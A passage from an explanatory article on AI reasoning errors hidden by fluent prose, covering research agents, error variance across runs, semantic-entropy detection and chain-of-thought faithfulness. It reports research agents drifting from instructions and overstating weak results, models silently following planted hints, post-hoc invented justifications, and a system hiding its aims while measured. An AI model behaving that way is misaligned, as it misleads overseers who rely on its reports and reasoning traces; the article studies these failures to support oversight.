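| New operation only | 0% | 0.29 |

In one example, the model had trained only on "substitute, then shift" and was asked to substitute twice. Starting from HUSP, it correctly substituted to get UHFC, but then shifted the letters to get HFCU instead of substituting again, which would have given HUSP. The output had the right form throughout, but it followed the pattern from training instead of the problem's instructions.

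In the test with a new pair of familiar operations, the model wrote the intermediate step correctly every time but almost never got the answer right. Conversely, a model that had learned "substitute, then shift" and was tested on "shift, then substitute" always wrote the wrong intermediate string but always gave the right answer, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

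Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning outside the training distribution can be "fluent yet logically inconsistent". "Fluent" applies only loosely to their main experiments, where the models wrote strings of letters instead of sentences. BLEU compares the output with the correct text rather than measuring fluency directly, so a score of 0.69 partly reflects the model's correct first step.

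Small model size alone doesn't explain the failure, at least up to 14 billion parameters. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and had seen only these puzzles, so Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two ordinary pretrained models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same task. Both got every familiar problem right. On new pairs of familiar operations, Llama got 8.5 percent exactly right and Qwen 0.01 percent, each with a BLEU score of 0.61.

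But this only partly answers the objection. The researchers had trained both models for 24,000 steps on a narrow set of puzzles, which may have taught them to apply a fixed pattern whatever the prompt. We can't tell from this result how a general-purpose model would do if someone explained the two operations in plain English. The models trained from scratch also overcame the failure quickly when the researchers added examples of the missing kind, equal to about 0.015 percent of the data.

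The paper also offers a theorem to explain why unfamiliar problems cause trouble. If the loss on any problem is at most B, and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over a training sample of n problems,

> test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

This is an upper limit on the loss, so it guarantees good results when Δ is small but doesn't predict bad ones when Δ is large. Once Δ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least B, which is already the worst possible loss. In the tests on new pairs, the training and test problems don't overlap, so Δ is 1 and the theorem allows any result from perfect to the worst possible. The case for the failure therefore rests on the experiments. They show convincingly that a model can learn the form of a derivation without learning a procedure that carries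 over to new cases, but not how often large models trained on varied data do this.

### Long work

Long tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake and more earlier text to keep track of. In the running-total test described earlier, mistakes already in that text also led some models to make new ones. In the tests by Jaiswal and colleagues, heavier compression hurt the models' handling of long texts more than short ones.

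The length of task that models can handle has grown very quickly. METR, which tests AI agents, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a given model completes half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts this at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

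But completing a task half the time is a low standard for work that nobody checks. If a model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time failed at a constant rate per hour of work, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under 4 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. Real failures don't arrive at a constant rate, so these figures only illustrate how a model can do impressive work on long tasks and still fail often enough to need supervision.

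Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, examined such failures in detail. They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and access to graphics processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

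The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for a software bug and other logistics. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had to design a way of detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The experiments were real, and the paper reported them honestly, but they couldn't support the conclusion.

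The agents also drifted from their instructions and even from their own plans. The researchers had asked for a long period of exploration before any writing. One agent scheduled 42 hours for it but settled on a method after 5. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led to rejection. Automated reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text without changing the research design.

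When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same problems appeared. But the sample is only two research questions, and the graders, who had their own answers to compare the papers with, knew that an AI had written them. The study also doesn't establish that the length of the tasks caused the failures, because it included no shorter version and both agents had given up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. Poor judgment early on would explain much of the result without any gradual decline.

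*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes research agents that also overstated weak results in their write-ups. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, the agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

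The papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were cautious by contrast. David Africa, the other grader, found the writing "dense and heavily hedged". A search of the agents' logs and code turned up no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. Both confident and cautious write-ups came with weak research, so tone would have been a poor guide to quality.

The problem persists in newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, on tasks from the organization's own work in November. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

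### When the prose fails too

A model's prose stays fluent after its reasoning degrades when the damage is moderate and the model is writing a kind of text it has practiced a lot. Otherwise, both can fail together.

Heavy compression can cause damage that is obvious to a reader. The uncompressed models that Ye and colleagues tested typically reached the limit of 2,048 tokens on fewer than 4 percent of questions. The worst pruned version reached it on about 45 percent, and those outputs repeated themselves or wandered without giving an answer. Gupta and colleagues cite research that describes two stages of quantization damage. At first the model's computations keep their structure but lose precision. At lower precision, essential components stop working. The first stage is probably more dangerous for a reader, because it can produce wrong answers in normal-looking text.

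Long tasks can also produce bad prose. Kirgis and colleagues found the first versions of the agents' papers so hard to follow that they asked the agents to rewrite them. Graders still gave the rewritten papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. The papers were grammatical but poorly organized, with the important points buried under qualifications and engineering details. This article counts organization as part of fluency.

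Models also lose fluency in languages they have seen little of. For *PLURAMATH*, Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026) had native speakers correct translations of 500 mathematics problems into 18 underrepresented languages, from Hindi to Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 native speakers. The researchers then tested 27 models. Accuracy was on average about 2 points lower than in widely used languages, and almost 5 points lower in Amharic and Chuvash. People who read a sample of the solutions found that several models often switched to English partway through, and that all the models they examined often wrote disfluent or incoherent reasoning.

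Some of this reflects the test, which cut many solutions short by stopping them at 2,000 tokens, but a length limit doesn't explain broken sentences. Models probably write fluently only in languages that were common in their training data. A model has seen so much English that its grammar survives damage that ruins its arithmetic, while its grammar in Chuvash is easier to damage. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had much steadier scores across all the languages than the smaller models did, so broken prose will probably become a rarer warning sign in languages like Chuvash too.

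## Errors that change from run to run

When a model knows a language well, its prose gives readers little warning that its reasoning has failed. Running the model again can reveal more. In the earlier sampling example, about 74 runs in 100 would end in 6,000 kilograms and 26 in 7,200. Each would read as settled, so someone who saw only one would not know that the other answer was also likely.

Leading models vary like this on ordinary office work. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026, *Same Feedback, Different Answer*) repeatedly asked eight of them the same questions about the same customer-support records, such as what the top three complaints were. They compared runs by theme churn, which is 0 when two runs return the same themes and 1 when they have none in common. Claude Opus 4.8, working from 1,000 records, averaged 0.765, which for two lists of five themes would mean only about one in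 common. Some of this variation is harmless, because there are several sensible ways to group complaints. But a manager who saw one list would have no reason to expect the next to be so different. The researchers' own agent, which draws on a stored set of categories, had a churn of 0.104, though they caution that they measured stability, not correctness.

Average scores can hide the variation. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tested ten models five times each on 28 tasks that require operating particle-physics software. The models' average scores barely changed between runs, with a typical standard deviation of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task switched between pass and fail at least once. As with the flipped answers of compressed models, gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Gains and losses don't always balance so well. In *When Elo Lies* (2026),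 MiniMax-M2 earned a programming-contest rating of 1,832 on one run and 1,483 on another, because it solved different problems from the same contests.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error comes from this kind of variation. They use a standard decomposition from statistics, in which bias is the error of the model's average behavior and variance is how far single runs stray from that average:

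> error = bias² + variance

Statisticians usually estimate the two parts by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues keep the model fixed and vary the random seed, and in some tests also the worked examples in the prompt. For a set of questions Q and a model f, they define error incoherence as

> error incoherence(Q, f) = Σᵢ variance(qᵢ, f) / Σᵢ error(qᵢ, f)

The result ranges from 0, when the model makes the same errors on every run, to 1, when its answers vary from run to run but are correct on average.

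Two hypothetical models could each be wrong half the time in different ways. Model A always fails the same half of the questions, while Model B is right half the time on every question. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, A's average score on each question it fails is 0, so its squared bias there is (1 − 0)² = 1 and its variance is 0. B's average score on every question is 0.5, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and its variance is also 0.25.

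| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

An ordinary accuracy score can't separate these models, and neither can one answer from each. Two runs on the same questions would begin to.

With pass–fail scoring, if a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to the error, 1 − p. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so on a single question it equals p, the model's success rate.

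Hägele and colleagues apply this squared-error form to software tasks, where each unit test passes or fails. For multiple-choice questions, their main results use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The error then splits into

> D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

where y puts all the probability on the right option, f is the model's distribution on one run, and f̄ is an average over runs (a geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1). This form also counts switching between two wrong options as variance, which pass–fail scoring ignores. The researchers got similar results with both approaches.

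### Longer reasoning

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety-related behavior, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question.

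The researchers sorted questions by how much reasoning the models wrote, and software tasks by how many actions the models took. Error incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Both bias and variance were higher on questions with longer reasoning, but variance rose more steeply.

Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. They split each question's answers at the median length. The longer half had much higher error incoherence but about the same accuracy.

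But when the researchers let models reason for longer by raising the reasoning budget, a setting that developers offer, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused the variation, a bigger budget should have increased it. Instead, a model's failure to settle on an answer may cause both the unusually long traces and the variation.

### Larger models

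The results on model size are mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. Their error incoherence fell with size on the easy groups and stayed level or rose on the hardest group, where the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent even on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than size did.

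Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less error of both kinds, but bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. They also drew on an earlier survey in which one group of scientists ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

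### Objections to the paper

Critics objected to the word "incoherence". In ordinary use, an incoherent reasoner contradicts itself or loses track of its argument. The paper's measure describes only how errors vary across runs. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0. A model that answers every question correctly 99 percent of the time scores 0.99 in the pass–fail form, even though it rarely fails. The faulty orchard answer lacks task coherence, but if the model made that mistake on every run, its error incoherence would be 0.

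Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this. One of them agreed that the term had caused confusion and said they had studied something closer to the consistency of errors across samples. They also revised their blog post about the work, where they now call the relationship between model intelligence and error incoherence "inconsistent".

That wording is relevant to another complaint, that the paper stressed the cases where larger models were more incoherent. An author replied that two of the three kinds of evidence on size did suggest that incoherence increases with size. Those two are the survey and the tiny networks trained to imitate an algorithm, so the evidence for actual language models remains mixed.

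Another objection is that harder questions may explain the link with reasoning length. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but critics think a subtler version of the problem remains. A short plausible argument may be available for only one or two of the options, while a long one can be made to support any of them. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, whatever model was answering, and the experiment can't rule this out. However, difficulty alone is not quite enough to explain the trend. In the pass–fail form, a question that the model always fails adds nothing to variance, so the measure rises when a larger share of questions are borderline, meaning that the model sometimes gets them right.

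Hägele and colleagues conclude more broadly that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is a lot to infer from test questions and models from 2025. Critics also noted that a system hiding its aims could behave well while anyone was measuring it. One author answered that measured trends predict future systems better than thought experiments do. The narrower finding still matters for oversight because much of the error on long, difficult problems changes from run to run, so running the model again has a fair chance of exposing it.

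### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, look for confabulations, which they define as fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. When they asked one model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They detect such changes by comparing the meanings of several answers to the same question. Comparing only the text would raise too many false alarms, since "6,000 kilograms" and "The orchard yields 6,000 kg" differ only in wording.

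The method samples several answers to the same question, usually ten. A language model then sorts them into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups:

> semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of group c. In the simplest version, which worked about as well as the full one, P(c) is the share of answers that fall in the group.

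Suppose ten runs on the orchard problem give 6,000 four times, 7,200 three times and 2,000 three times (from forgetting that each tree fills three crates). The semantic entropy is

> −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361 ≈ 1.09 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. A score of 1.09 is a clear warning that any single answer may be wrong, and computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

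Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including school-level word problems. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy computed from the exact wording and 0.698 for a method in which the model judges whether its own answer is true.

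The models in those tests were small or are now old. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tried the standard method on GPT-5.4 with seven sets of questions, and it scored between 0.48 and 0.62. The scores were low mainly because the sampled answers often all landed in one group, which makes the entropy zero. Across the four models tested, this happened for 39 to 99 percent of the questions that produced false answers, depending on the set.

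Some of that drop probably comes from how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. Farquhar and colleagues checked whether answers implied each other, but Pawar and colleagues compared their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two sentences that differ in one digit can have very similar embeddings. On synthetic financial texts, the standard method scored 0.49 for GPT-5.4, while a variant that kept the degrees of similarity instead of forming groups scored 0.75, so the answers had probably differed in ways that the grouping missed. This matters for reasoning errors because 6,000 and 7,200 might end up in the same group.

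Answers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Pawar and colleagues, for example, used a question about how many people sit on a criminal jury. The number depends on the jurisdiction, so 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers.

Several newer methods try to improve on semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by estimating the entropy from the model's internal activity on a single answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) adds the model's raw scores for its tokens, which can still be informative when all the samples agree. Both need access to the inside of the model. Pawar and colleagues used only what a commercial service returns, the text and some token probabilities. Their best-performing approach trains a classifier on the token probabilities and the disagreement between answers. It led or tied in 11 of 26 comparisons, but it needs labeled examples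 from the task. No method won everywhere, and on GPT-5.4 the best score for each set of questions ranged from 0.67 to 0.81.

### Combining the runs

Combining repeated runs can also improve an answer. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to the GPQA questions over groups of up to 32 runs. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. In the sampling example, a majority vote over many runs would almost always give 6,000. But if the model had produced 240 more often than 200, the vote would almost always give 7,200 and hide the occasional correct run.

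Comparing answers across runs works best for short questions with short answers. Running one of the agents' research projects described earlier ten times would cost up to $30,000 in model credit, and someone would then have to decide which of the ten papers agreed. An agent also can't average over several attempts once it has sent a payment or deleted a file. And because only the final answers are compared, the method would miss a model that always reaches the right answer through an invalid step.

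### The error repeated every time

If all ten runs give 7,200, the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be if all ten gave 6,000. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address systematic errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much error detection depends on this variation. They took trivia and science questions that a model had answered wrongly, sampled 15 more answers to each, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. It can do worse than guessing (0.5) because self-consistent errors almost always get the lowest possible entropy, while some correct answers vary a little and so look more suspicious.

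Varying errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Resampling would therefore catch a shrinking share of the mistakes on such questions. Two differences between the studies may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding by Hägele and colleagues that larger models' errors on hard questions stay just as variable or become more so. Tan and colleagues used short factual questions, which are closer to the easy groups in the Hägele study, where errors also became more consistent with size. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a lower temperature, which makes answers vary less.

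A model can learn common misconceptions from its training text, so they are a likely source of repeated errors. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong.

An error can also become consistent partway through an answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined false claims in long answers by Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. False claims that directly followed another false claim were almost four times as common as those that began a series, and their semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower. Likewise, resampling only what follows "240 × 30 =" in the orchard answer would give 7,200 nearly every time, so the new runs have to start from the original problem.

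A different model may not share the error. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model process the first model's answer, and trained a small classifier on the internal activity of both to detect errors. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, adding Llama-3.1-70B as the second model raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.88. This advantage may shrink as models grow. Hägele and colleagues cite research showing that larger models tend to make more similar errors, even when they come from different developers.

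## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A reader looking for the source of an error would naturally check the reasoning trace, which comparisons of answers across runs or models don't use. How much the reader can learn from the trace depends on whether it is faithful to the computation behind the answer. Researchers can't check this directly because nobody fully understands what happens inside a large model, so they use indirect tests. Some researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Others change or remove reasoning steps to see whether the answer changes, or try to read the answer from the model's internal activity before the model writes it.

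### Planting a hint

Suppose someone adds a remark to the orchard problem that a Stanford professor believes the answer is 7,200, and a model that had answered 6,000 now answers 7,200. If the model multiplies 240 by 30 in its written reasoning and never mentions the professor, a reader would attribute the mistake to a slip about the storm and not realize that the remark caused it.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested models on sets of similar prompts that differed in some biasing feature. As the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, this feature affected the models' answers but never appeared in their reasoning traces. In 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested whether people can trust the traces of two newer reasoning models. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1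 did so 39 percent of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with hints that pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases the hint made the model switch to that option, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. Models acknowledged a hint from a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, but acknowledged a hint that they had chosen the option in an earlier conversation only 35.5 percent of the time.

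These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, almost twice its score in the 2025 study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgment explain the gap. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young ran three classifiers on the same traces and got overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent. The ranking of models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one classifier and seventh under another. A standard that requires only words related to the hint is much easier to meet than one that requires the reasoning to depend on the hint.

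Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a third study of the same models, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the traces and the visible answers separately for keywords. In 55.4 percent of the cases where a model followed a hint, the keywords appeared only in the trace, and in 11.8 percent they appeared in neither. GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times without using any of the keywords in its visible answers. The method is crude because it misses paraphrases and its keyword lists include ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent", but stray matches alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

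Planted hints are artificial, and rates measured with them don't apply to everyday use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found unfaithful traces on ordinary prompts without hints, at fairly low rates.

### Changing a step

If a model's answer depends on what it has written, changing a step should change the answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models in 2023 by cutting the written reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording steps. The effect on the answer varied a great deal between tasks, and it also varied with model size. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* recounts that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its written reasoning more than smaller or larger models in the same family did.

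Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger version. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in several steps, corrupted one step of each answer, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Then they counted how often the model followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Followed the bad step |
|---|---|---|
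| School-level mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers changed numbers and operators in the mathematics problems but inserted false statements in the others. So they also tested the missing combinations. False statements misled the model on only 6.5 percent of the mathematics problems, while wrong numbers misled it on 64.5 percent of hard arithmetic puzzles. Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the explained variation to task difficulty. The kind of error probably matters too, since false statements misled the model less than a quarter of the time on the same puzzles.

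On an easy problem, the model can work out the right value from the question whatever the trace contains, so the written steps reveal little about where the answer came from. On a hard problem, it builds on what it has written, including the mistakes. But the test measures only whether the text constrains the answer, and a step can do that without matching the model's internal computation. All three models in the study were small, and the one trained on a larger reasoning model's traces followed bad steps less often.

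### Reading the answer before the model writes it

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B would eventually choose, using only the activity up to a given point in the reasoning trace. They compared the probes with two other methods, which were interrupting the model to make it answer immediately and using a second language model to classify whether the unfinished trace had reached an answer.

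On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes and the interrupted models were accurate almost from the start, long before the written reasoning indicated a choice. The researchers call such reasoning performative. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. A probe predicted the final answer with over 90 percent confidence throughout.

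The written reasoning tracked the models' internal progress more closely on graduate-level science questions, which are harder than MMLU. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe and the text reader improved as the trace went on, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the science questions, where its writing kept pace with its internal progress. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, so it still wrote some performative reasoning on hard questions. On MMLU, larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family also had the answer available earlier than smaller ones did. As models improve, more questions become easy for them, and their traces on those questions may reveal less.

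A model that does need to reason can also settle on its answer early. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) kept only traces in which written reasoning had clearly improved the model's confidence in its answer. They cut each trace after every sentence and made the model answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Gemma-4-26B reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the trace, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. The models often kept questioning and rechecking their answers after that, but this had little effect on the result.

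To test this, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition problems. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when they changed 20 percent of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27 and 72 percent, respectively. Text after the boundary therefore affects the answer much less, but it still has some effect when many of its numbers are changed.

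This seems to conflict with a finding by Boppana and colleagues that backtracking usually reflects real uncertainty. They found moments of reconsideration or sudden realization about twice as often per step when the probe had not been confident all along. Both findings can be true, because models may recheck more when they are unsure and many of their rechecks may still come too late to matter.

Early information about an answer also doesn't show that the model has decided on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can find an answer that the model would not yet give if interrupted. In that study, the model's preferred answer usually became stably correct only near the end of the trace. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe could predict a model's decisions no better than a reader of the prompt text could until three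 quarters of the way through the reasoning. The probe's AUROC rose to 0.976 at the end, but by then it may simply have been picking up what the model had just written.

Intervening on the model's internal activity gives stronger evidence. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found a pattern of activity that predicted the answer before the trace began, then strengthened or weakened that pattern to make the model change its answer. In the resulting traces, the model sometimes invented facts that supported the new answer and sometimes drew a conclusion that didn't follow from true facts. Many traces contained both errors. So a model can produce a justification for an answer that its written reasoning didn't determine. Because the experiment forced the change of answer, it doesn't show how often this happens without interference.

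### Do the tests measure the same thing?

A trace compresses a large amount of computation into a few paragraphs, so it must omit most of what influenced the answer. It can do so without misrepresenting what it includes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test does not distinguish omission from misrepresentation.

They gave three small models hints and found, as others had, that at least 80 percent of the affected traces never mentioned them. They then tested these "unfaithful" traces in other ways. Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent in one. Another test makes a model unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be tested this way contained a step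 that changed the answer when unlearned. They also found that a hint can influence the answer partly through a trace that never mentions it. In the orchard example, the professor's remark might lead the model to write "240 × 30", and that line would then produce 7,200. The trace would omit the remark but include a step that helped produce the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question and computed the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, that chance approached 90 percent with 16 traces. They take this as a sign that single traces are incomplete rather than deceptive. But a model that mentions a hint in one trace out of eight would have a 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, or 88 percent, chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 traces, and someone reading a single trace would still usually miss it. Sampling more traces hardly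 raised the chance for hints hidden in metadata or visual markers.

The metrics have other problems. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several of them on two models, one of which mentioned hints more often. One metric, based on how much the output changes when the trace is removed, rated the other model as more faithful. This test treats mentioning a hint as the standard of faithfulness, an assumption Zaman and Srivastava dispute. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that no gold-standard metric exists. Researchers can build tasks where they know the true reasoning, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that results from such tasks may not generalize. It also notes that training a model to do better on one metric may not improve its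 score on another.

### A derivation that a program can check

Validity is easier to test than faithfulness, at least for the iGSM word problems described earlier. Puduppully and colleagues illustrate their check with a problem about manatees, paraphrased here. Each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. A manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. An estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh contain?

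With arithmetic modulo 23, as before, the correct derivation has five steps:

1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21.
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 39, which wraps around to 16.
5. Organs per marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 336, which wraps around to 14.

The walruses are irrelevant, and the answer is 14. If the model writes m = A + w in the fourth step, m is still 16 and the answer is still 14, because A and Q are both 21. But the step now adds the number of manatees in a marsh to the number of ilea in a manatee, which makes no sense as a count of organs. The checker rejects the step because the problem requires Q. If each manatee had 6 salivary glands instead of 21, the correct method would give m = 1 and an answer of 21, while the faulty one would still give 14.

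The earlier figure of 31.6 percent, for right answers with invalid traces on the hardest problems (23 operations), comes from one model with 124 million parameters. A model from a second training run was 10 points less accurate on these problems, and one from a third run, with twice as much training, was about as accurate as the first. In all three, the share of right answers with invalid traces was between 29 and 32 percent.

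### Training on scrambled and borrowed traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces that they had deliberately spoiled. The "swapped" version paired each problem and its correct answer with the trace from an unrelated problem. For the "shuffled" versions, the researchers randomly reordered the tokens in the first 10, 30 or 50 percent of a trace's sentences and left the rest intact. They trained another model to give the answer without a trace.

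| Training traces | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

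None of the models trained on swapped or shuffled traces ever wrote a valid trace. The model trained on swapped traces would write about canned peas and broth, then correctly answer a question about a shark's bones. It got 81.7 percent of problems right within the training range, but the model without traces did better, so the swapped traces didn't help. Most of those problems were short enough to solve without writing anything down. On problems with 15 or more operations, the swapped-trace model did little better than always answering zero, which would score about 15 percent.

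With 30 percent of the sentences in its traces shuffled, the model still solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model without traces. A trace can therefore support a computation without being a derivation that anyone could follow. The improvement may have come from the sentences that were still readable, which were the majority, or from the original names and numbers that remained in the scrambled block. The checker also marks a whole trace invalid if it has one scrambled block at the start.

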